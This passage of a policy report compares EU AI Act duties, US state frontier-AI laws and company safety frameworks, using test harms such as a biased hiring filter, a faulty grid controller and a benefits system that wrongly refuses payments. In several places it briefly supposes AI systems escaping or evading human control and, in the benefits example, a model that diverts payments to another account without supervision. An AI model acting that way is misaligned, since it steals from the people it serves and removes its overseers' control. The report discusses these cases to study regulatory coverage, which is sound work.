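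Civil-society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become optional. Reporters Without Borders left the process over what it saw as weak protection for reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also complained to the Commission, arguing that a code of practice could not narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed on.

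Meta refused to sign the final code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that European rules could slow the development of AI. The companies' loudest public complaints were about copyright and outside testing, so they do not prove that industry pressure removed discrimination from the list. Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory, however, objected that model developers had better access to the drafters than civil-society groups had.

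The drafting chairs had a narrower task than many of their critics wanted. In a statement carried by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they described the chapter as a way to comply with one subset of the Act's duties, those for providers of the most advanced models. The chapter states that it covers models, not AI systems. On this view, an employer's biased filter falls under the high-risk rules, which apply whether the filter uses a frontier model or a few hundred lines of old code.

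That argument about hiring is good but incomplete. If fifty employers buy hiring filters from different companies and all the filters run on one model, all fifty may reject the same woman for the same reason. Each supplier can test its own product, but the model's developer is in the best position to find and fix the shared cause. The high-risk list also omits many uses, including ordinary career advice from a chatbot.

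The final text, published in July 2025, partly addressed the critics' objections. Signatories must now consider all five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, before deciding which are systemic. However, it did not restore discrimination to the required list. Whether the compromise works depends on how carefully companies do this and whether the Commission challenges superficial answers.

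### The hiring filter

A system for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates is high-risk under Annex III. The Act exempts some minor tools, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, but not tools that profile people. A program that ranks applicants on their personal data profiles them, so it is not exempt.

Most of the duties belong to the provider, usually the software company. It must check its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to reduce that bias, test the system and write instructions for the employer. It can normally carry out the required conformity assessment itself. The employer, which the Act calls a deployer because it uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee the filter, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is in use. An employer that is a public authority must also assess the filter's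 effect on fundamental rights, though private employers usually don't have to.

If the employer discovers a serious incident, it has to inform the provider and the authorities. Recognising one is difficult because EU law can permit a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages women if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The provider may therefore have to decide whether its own product has broken the law, even though it has an interest in finding that it hasn't.

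*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and should at least make testing easier. Among other changes, it lets more organisations use especially sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. An employer could use the provision to check whether its filter marks down an ethnic minority. Checking for bias against women would not usually require it, because EU data protection law doesn't treat a person's sex as especially sensitive data.

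### The faulty grid controller

The grid controller is harder to classify than the hiring filter, even though a blackout could hurt far more people. For infrastructure, Annex III covers only "safety components" used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The original definition included any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a grid controller would easily have met it. The Omnibus shifted the emphasis to the provider's intentions, so a component has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce such dangers. Its recitals exclude systems meant solely to automate tasks or improve performance.

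The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, further limit which systems count as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from an Irish law firm, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the organisation using it must be one that its government has designated as a critical entity. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but unregulated at a small local one.

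The European Commission's examples draw fine distinctions. A pressure sensor in a drinking-water system is high-risk, but software that predicts grid imbalances 15 minutes ahead is not. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in this software could destabilise the grid, but considers the link to the harm indirect. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald, but one that detects anomalies and warns the control room of a coming outage is not, because the operators have other safeguards.

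The faulty controller may or may not count as a safety component, depending on its purpose. If it is meant to disconnect equipment before the equipment overheats, it probably does count, and its provider must assess how it might fail and test it for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The operator must supervise it and stop using it if it becomes dangerous. If it is meant to balance supply and demand at the lowest cost, the provider can argue that it merely optimises performance, even though its failure would cause the same blackout.

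The provider of a high-risk controller would have two days to report a serious and irreversible blackout. If equivalent EU rules already require it to report such events, it reports the blackout under those rules and only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. If the controller isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require its provider to report the blackout. This is less alarming because electricity companies have other legal duties, but it means that Annex III's section on critical infrastructure covers much less of it than the heading suggests.

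### The attack on the water utility

The main duty falls on the company that developed the model, if the model is advanced enough to count as a systemic risk. Under the code, the company must assess whether the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. It might test whether the model can find weaknesses in industrial software or carry out the steps of an attack on a simulated network. It must then show that its safeguards, such as refusals and account monitoring, keep the risk acceptable.

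The company must send the Commission's AI Office a report on these risks and safeguards before it puts the model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. It must also assign roles to the people inside the company who are responsible for the risks, though no comparable set of roles protects a rejected job applicant. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance.

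If the attack causes a serious and irreversible disruption, the company has two days to tell the AI Office. The code also sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but only for breaches of the model itself, such as the theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work). A failed attack on the utility, or one that engineers quickly undo, may trigger neither deadline. The company may also never learn that its model was involved, especially if the attacker downloaded the weights and ran them privately.

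Nobody has this duty if the attacker used a model below the systemic-risk level. The attacker has committed a crime either way, and the utility may have to report the attack under EU cybersecurity law. The AI Act does little for the utility's defences, because the Commission's draft guidelines exclude tools used only for cybersecurity from the high-risk infrastructure category.

### What applies in December 2026

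| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties; labels for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for making intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
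| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from their original dates of August 2026 and August 2027. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The delay affects both groups of harm, since the duties for the hiring filter and the grid controller now start in December 2027. Rules on equality, data protection and electricity supply still apply in the meantime.

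According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk Annex III system already in use before the deadline is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs a filter in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for years without meeting the new requirements. Few filters may stay unchanged for that long, because suppliers update software often, but how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

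Since August, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, including models that help with an attack. It can demand information, test a model, order changes and impose fines. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has also set up a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent experts. The AI Office supervises AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, with some exceptions, and national authorities supervise most others.

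The newest bans address a sociotechnical harm by covering systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), from another Irish law firm, explains that a provider breaks the rule if it intends the system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The technical ability to make the material is not enough on its own to put a system under the ban. Users break the rule when they set out to make the material, but not when a system produces it by accident.

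These bans show that the code's list of four risks is a poor guide to what EU lawmakers take seriously. The code mentions sexual images made without consent only among the further risks to consider, yet their makers can now face the Act's highest fines. Lawmakers could ban this conduct directly because it is easy to describe and has almost no legitimate use. Bias in hiring is much harder to ban this way because employers can legitimately use software to compare applicants.

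Visible enforcement has barely begun. On 2 December, the day the bans took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It sent these requests for information under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and they do not establish that a company broke the law. The announcements that The Brussels Times covered in August and December mention no fine under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines on the new bans are still a draft, open for comments until 8 January 2027.

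## American state laws that separate catastrophe from discrimination

The EU regulates both groups of harm in one statute, whereas American states have mostly written separate laws. Most state AI laws and proposals focus on matters such as bias and discrimination, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, but a law that New York's governor signed in December 2025 concerns catastrophes involving frontier models. California had passed a similar law three months earlier, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three have much in common with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

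### How the thresholds work

To count as a catastrophe under these laws, a harm must reach a severity threshold, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also have a listed cause, the model must have contributed to it, and in the newer laws all the damage must come from one incident. Even a harm above the threshold falls outside the definition if it fails one of the other conditions.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined four kinds of "critical harm". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was the same level of harm caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The fourth was "other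 grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, which left the list open. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to that bill, exactly one year after the veto. The table compares the vetoed bill with the three enacted laws. It draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

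| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as amended, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Causes that count | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparable grave harms | Expert-level help with weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful oversight; a model evading control | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
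| Must come from one incident | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as SB 53 |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
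| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. A company that has assessed its model under California's law can reuse most of that work in the other two states, but any gap in California's wording is also in their laws.

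California and New York both changed their definitions of catastrophe before finalizing them. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft of SB 53 that set the minimum at more than 100 people and counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law lowered the minimum to more than 50 people and covered only a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that legislators passed in June 2025, required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", and had no single-incident condition. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated replaced this with California's definition.

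Legislators also had to decide how much a model must contribute to a harm for the law to cover it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047 counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The enacted laws cover risks to which the model would "materially contribute". They exclude information that is publicly accessible in a similar form elsewhere, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook does not create a catastrophic risk under these laws.

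The definition mainly determines which risks a developer must plan for. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise its assessments when it releases a model. It must also report "critical safety incidents". The threshold for some of these is much lower, at one injury resulting from a loss of control or the theft of the model's weights. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

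### Disasters outside the definition

SB 53's list of causes leaves out some threats to public safety, not only discrimination. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave someone precise instructions for attacking a water utility, if the damage was large enough. SB 53 covers expert help only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers a cyberattack if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so the definition apparently excludes an attack directed by a hacker who uses the model as an adviser, even if hundreds of people die.

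The faulty grid controller is probably outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk too. The law's opening findings mention catastrophic risks from malfunctions, but a blackout that starts with a bad sensor reading is neither a cyberattack nor one of the four listed crimes. It would count only if a court accepted that the controller had evaded its user's control. Of the six test harms, only the AI system that escapes human control is clearly on the list, and it counts only if it threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

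### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination. It required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination". The definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Colorado's Not Finished Regulating AI*, included unlawful "differential treatment or impact" on grounds such as sex, race and disability. So the law covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, as federal employment law does.

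The 2024 Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in April an AI developer challenged it in court, where the US government intervened in support of the challenge. In May, Colorado replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what the state dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, the yearly impact assessment and the requirement for companies to report themselves to the attorney general.

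The new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It protects employees and job applicants as well as customers, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The organisation using the system must tell people about it beforehand. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days. On request, it must also let them correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", offer a review by a trained person with the authority to change the result.

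A woman rejected by a hiring filter would therefore learn that software had ranked her, and she could ask a human to review the decision. But under the new law the employer no longer has to assess whether the filter ranks women lower as a group, and an explanation of one decision is unlikely to reveal a pattern that appears only across thousands of them.

The start date for enforcement is uncertain. Jones Walker reports that a federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from starting enforcement, although companies must still comply from January. The attorney general's office has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this commitment is not binding, and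 asks for a twelve-month grace period after the final rules are published. The draft rules also cover a separate Colorado law on chatbots.

In September 2026, California banned employers from dismissing workers on the decision of an AI system alone. Enforcing such a ban requires proof that no person took part in the decision, but not proof of bias. The ban does not protect job applicants whom a filter rejects.

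### Duties, proof and remedies

The laws on catastrophe apply to the company that trained the model and put no duties on a bank or hospital that uses it. Colorado's law applies to both developers and users, but puts most of the duties on users because they deal with the people affected. Developers have to pass on instructions and describe the system's known limitations. Because this duty covers only known limitations, developers have little reason to look for others.

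Neither kind of law requires the attorney general to prove that an AI system harmed anyone. A large developer violates California's SB 53 if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to file a required report or breaks its own framework. If a model killed 60 people but its developer had followed its framework and reported on time, SB 53 would impose no penalty. In Colorado, failing to provide a required notice, explanation or review is a violation.

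The earlier versions imposed stronger duties. SB 1047 required reasonable care to prevent critical harms, the June 2025 version of RAISE banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms, and Colorado's 2024 Act required reasonable care against discrimination. Duties like these let a court judge whether a company behaved responsibly, but under the current laws it can mostly check only whether the company made the required disclosures. Both kinds of law lost the stronger duties, so focusing on catastrophe did not preserve them.

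Maximum penalties also fell. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The June 2025 version of RAISE also set a $10 million maximum for a first violation, but the final version lowered it to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

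SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 provide no compensation to victims of a catastrophe, and only the attorney general in each state can seek the penalties. All three laws leave other legal remedies in place, so a bereaved family could still sue for negligence. Colorado's new law also relies on the attorney general, with fines of up to $20,000 according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), but it gives individuals something they can request themselves.

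### A loss of $900 million

Suppose a contractor handling benefit claims for several states uses an AI system built on a frontier model. Over a year, the system wrongly refuses 1,000,000 people a payment of $900 each. The total loss is $900 million, below California's $1 billion threshold. At $900 each, the errors would have to affect at least 1,111,112 people to exceed it.

A larger total loss would count under SB 53 only if more than $1 billion of it came from a single incident. The law doesn't define "incident". If each refusal is a separate incident, the largest loss from any one of them is $900. The state could argue that the incident was a faulty update that caused every refusal, but this is harder if the errors built up over a year as staff changed settings and data.

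The harm must also have a cause on the definition's list. The system has not helped to make a weapon, attacked a computer or evaded control. Nor has it committed theft, because a human clerk who refused the same claims by mistake would not be a thief. The loss could therefore be $9 billion in one night and still fall outside the definition. The same would be true if more than 50 people became seriously ill because they went without medicine, even though that is enough victims to meet the threshold.

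| Version of the case | Total loss | More than $1 billion? | One incident? | Listed cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people wrongly refused $900 over a year | $900 million | No | Probably not | No |
| 1,000,000 people wrongly refused $1,200 over a year | $1.2 billion | Yes | Probably not | No |
| 1,000,000 people wrongly refused $1,200 in one night after an update | $1.2 billion | Yes | Arguably | No |
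| The model, unsupervised, diverts the same payments to another account in one night | $1.2 billion | Yes | Arguably | Yes, theft |

The claimants lose the same amount in the last two rows, but only the last could count as a catastrophic risk. This may be justified, since a model that steals without supervision could do many other dangerous things. Still, the definition depends on whether a model behaves alarmingly as well as on how much damage results.

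SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the original case. The $900 million loss is above its $500 million threshold, and the bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident. But a mistaken refusal is not ordinarily a crime, and the open-ended part of the definition probably wouldn't have covered the case, because lost benefit payments are a poor fit for "public safety and security".

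Colorado's new law might help people harmed by an AI system's errors, because it covers public benefits, lending and insurance, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. It requires explanations and reviews after any adverse outcome, whether or not the system discriminates. The 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care would have been less useful if the errors affected everyone equally, because it concerned discrimination.

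But the law protects only people in Colorado, and they get a review only if they request one. If 100,000 of the claimants lived there, they would have lost a total of $90 million. If one in twenty requested a review and every request succeeded, they would recover 5,000 × $900 = $4.5 million. Recovering the rest would depend on older remedies, such as a class action or a claim that the state had denied people due process. Those remedies may well be more effective than any of the AI laws, but they can be used only after someone notices the pattern.

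### Why legislators wrote separate laws

The sponsors' public statements give clearer reasons for regulating severe risks than for leaving discrimination out. Fortune (2024) reported that state senator Scott Wiener called SB 1047 a "reasonable, light-touch bill" that would help California get ahead of the risks of a powerful technology. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE, argued in the New York Senate that AI should meet the same standard of care as any other risky product, according to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. His argument would apply equally to biased hiring software.

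According to SB 53's findings, legislators wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A law on discrimination could not spare small companies so easily, because a small company can sell a hiring filter to thousands of employers. SB 53's scope is therefore narrow partly because legislators wanted to regulate only a few large developers.

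In his veto message, Newsom criticised the scope of SB 1047, though he did not ask for a law on discrimination. He wrote that a bill limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The EU's list of high-risk uses is based on those considerations.

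Yet SB 53 also selects models by computing power rather than by how people use them. Its duties differ from SB 1047's much more than its scope does. SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care and no yearly audit, and it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, a difference the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted while the bill was in progress. The burden on developers probably mattered more to Newsom than the range of harms, though he may have weighed them differently in 2024.

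Supporters of separate laws can cite lopsided votes. The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 to 9 (Fortune, 2024), and the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 (Carahsoft, *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A bill that also regulated hiring and lending would have affected many more businesses and given them a reason to oppose it. Their opposition might have resembled the Chamber of Commerce's detailed objections to Colorado's rules.

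The votes are limited evidence that bills pass more easily when they cover only one group of harms. Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, also had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, so bills on discrimination and other unfair decisions can win votes too. SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 26-189 all lacked the strongest duties of the versions before them, which may have helped them pass as much as their narrow subjects did. None of these bills covered both groups of harms, so they offer no direct comparison, and the EU has passed a law that covers both.

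### What separation gains and loses

Separate laws can put each duty on the company best able to carry it out. A benefits contractor cannot test a frontier model for knowledge of biological weapons, but it can record whom it refuses and why. Separate laws also let regulators specialise. Companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California, and to the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois. An emergency agency is well suited to handling reports of a dangerous loss of control over a model, but not complaints about job applications. New York put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and might have been able to handle both.

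Neither kind of law clearly covers some harms. Suppose a caseworker gives a general-purpose chatbot several benefit claims and asks which to refuse. Colorado's law excludes such a chatbot if it is not intended for important decisions about people and its usage policy prohibits that use, so the caseworker's employer might argue that the law does not apply. SB 53 does not require the developer to assess the risk of wrongful refusals. The developer may therefore have no duty under either law to find out whether its model recommends them.

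The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House science office published in October 2022, was much broader. It applied to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, with no minimum number of victims. Its first principle was that people should be protected from "unsafe or ineffective systems", which meant testing a system for its intended use before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. Separate principles covered discrimination, privacy, explanations and access to a human.

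One of the Blueprint's examples was a sepsis prediction model used in hundreds of hospitals. It performed worse than its designer claimed and tired out staff with false alarms. A model like that could satisfy SB 1047, which covered only critical harms, and still be unsafe for the patients whose illness it missed. The benefits system would also fail the Blueprint's test, because it does not do its intended job of identifying who should be paid.

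The Blueprint was nonbinding guidance, however, so a company could ignore it without being fined. SB 53 covers far fewer harms but creates duties that a court can enforce. The EU's AI Act is both broad and legally binding, so the Blueprint's weakness came from being guidance rather than from its breadth.

States could close some of the gaps without merging their laws. SB 53 would cover the $1.2 billion versions of the benefits case if legislators restored the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and added wrongful refusals to its list of causes. The main duty would still fall on the developer of the underlying model, who may never see the claims. A requirement to look for repeated errors would fit better in a law like Colorado's, which already applies to the organisation making the decisions.

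## What AI companies put in their frontier safety frameworks

Several AI companies published their own rules for dangerous models, called frontier safety frameworks, before California or the EU required them to. A framework lists the capabilities that could make a model dangerous, the tests the company runs for them, and the safeguards it promises to have in place before release. A harm covered by the framework can delay a release, while other harms fall under policies that may never specify how bad a result would have to be to delay one.

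### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on itself. OpenAI adds a capability to this list only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
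- Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

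Even if "hundreds of billions" of dollars means only $200 billion, OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm is 200 times the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. A hiring filter that cost each wrongly rejected applicant $10,000 in wages would have to wrongly reject 20 million people to reach $200 billion. OpenAI could still exclude the filter because employers discriminated long before 2021 and the losses would build up gradually.

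Of the other test harms, the attack on the water utility fits the cybersecurity category if the damage could be large enough. The self-improvement category covers part of the danger from an AI system that escapes human control. The blackout doesn't clearly fit any category, even though it threatens public safety. It comes from a controller that misreads a sensor, while OpenAI plans its safeguards around malicious users and misaligned models (models that act against what people intended).

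The criteria also leave more room for judgement than they seem to. OpenAI describes the danger of self-improvement as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with "hard-to-predict" consequences, which is an odd fit for a list of measurable risks. It leaves nuclear weapons off the tracked list because, it says, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and builders face other barriers, such as getting fissile material. It puts them among its "Research Categories", capabilities that don't meet the criteria but that it considers worth studying in case they become dangerous.

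### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each tracked category. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel pathogen. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

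The company first runs automated tests, which are only proxies for the danger. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results and any other evidence, then recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed. It also assesses the safeguards. Senior management can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

These rules have interrupted model development. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), work on Astra then had to meet the company's strictest security standard, and a significant number of training and testing jobs stayed paused until they met it. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, saying that with the right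 tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Under the framework, a poor score for discrimination could not have triggered these measures.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

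### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's original framework, the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, included persuasion as a risk category. Its Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and did not make it a Research Category either.

OpenAI said it left persuasion risks out of its framework because they did not fit its criteria, which focus on severe harm as the company defines it, and because many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would instead address these risks through its terms of service and monitoring after release.

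The main obstacle for persuasion was severity, and neither reason was that persuasion is impossible to measure. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A political campaign could use a model to manipulate enough voters to win a national election without anyone dying, and the economy might even grow. Most people would still call this a severe harm, but it would not clearly meet OpenAI's definition.

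Some persuasion could meet OpenAI's standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots caused 2,000 deaths by talking 1,000,000 people out of a treatment that would have saved 1 in 500 of them. OpenAI might reply that doctors and journalists would have months to notice and respond, so the harm would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable. This is a fair point about the campaign as a whole, but the deaths that happened before anyone noticed could not be undone.

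In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the original framework, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He accepted that society would have to deal with many aspects of the problem, but did not think this excused OpenAI. He wanted persuasion to return at least as a Research Category. This request is reasonable because OpenAI kept studying nuclear weapons after deciding that it could not track them properly.

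### Manipulation in later frameworks

The EU's code of practice brought harmful manipulation back into scope by making it one of the four risks that signatories must assess. A sample framework from METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models, shows how a company might respond. For each of the four risks, it describes capability tiers and the safeguards required at each tier.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the EU code and California's SB 53. It lists the same four risks as the code and uses California's threshold for deaths and damage. The company's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm very differently, and OpenAI (2026) says it remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

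OpenAI's newer framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. That explanation is not very convincing, because OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory but wrote them anyway, and it had already written levels for persuasion in 2023.

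OpenAI's better argument is that monitoring works better against many kinds of manipulation than testing does. An influence operation may consist of hundreds of accounts posting ordinary-looking messages, and an investigator can see the pattern only when the accounts are active. But monitoring starts after release, so it cannot justify delaying a model. It also reveals little about what people do with models they run on their own computers.

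In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. A single misleading advertisement would therefore not count. DeepMind has shown that a company can write a threshold for manipulation, although testers still need a lot of judgment to apply the terms "substantially" and "high-stakes".

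Anthropic acknowledged the risk of persuasion but left it out of the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, considering it too poorly understood to support a commitment. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, weakened the policy's commitments. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Adding a social harm to a safety framework achieves less if the company can continue development after finding that harm.

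### What experiments on persuasion can measure

Researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness by comparing what people believe or do after talking to it with what they believe or do after talking to a person. Persuasion is therefore a good test of the claim that social harms are too vague to measure, which people sometimes use to defend short lists of risks.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by researchers from the British AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a useful measure because giving up money is stronger evidence of persuasion than telling a researcher that you have changed your mind.

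Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is, even against strong human competitors. But under OpenAI's criterion, a test must closely track the potential for severe harm, and a donation to a good cause is not a harm. A model may also persuade someone with accurate facts and sound reasons. For the experiment to test manipulation, researchers would also have to check whether the model lied, exploited a weakness or pushed people towards something they later regretted.

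The effect on an election is harder to predict, because it also depends on how many voters talk to the chatbot. Suppose 1,000,000 people vote and the losing side is 20,000 votes behind. If 10,000 people switched to the losing side, the election would be tied, since each switch narrows the gap by two votes. A chatbot that changes the votes of 5% of the people it talks to would have to reach 200,000 supporters of the leading side, or 20% of all voters. At 15%, it would have to reach about 67,000.

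Those numbers are invented, and they depend on the effect lasting until polling day and the other side doing nothing. Both campaigns might use chatbots and largely cancel each other out. Many voters would refuse to discuss politics with a machine. A result about donations is not enough to determine how large these effects are, and it is even weaker evidence about public debate over several years, in which people might become better informed, more cynical or tired of being persuaded.

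Tests for biological weapons have the same gap, however. OpenAI tests whether a model can provide information useful for making a weapon, from the initial idea to release, and whether it can use tools to order materials. Nobody checks the results against actual deaths. It is probably easier to describe how laboratory advice could lead to an epidemic than how a persuasive chatbot could damage a democracy, and the possible death toll justifies acting on weaker evidence. But in both cases, the test measures a capability, and someone has to judge what people would do with it.

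### Where bias, child safety and misinformation go

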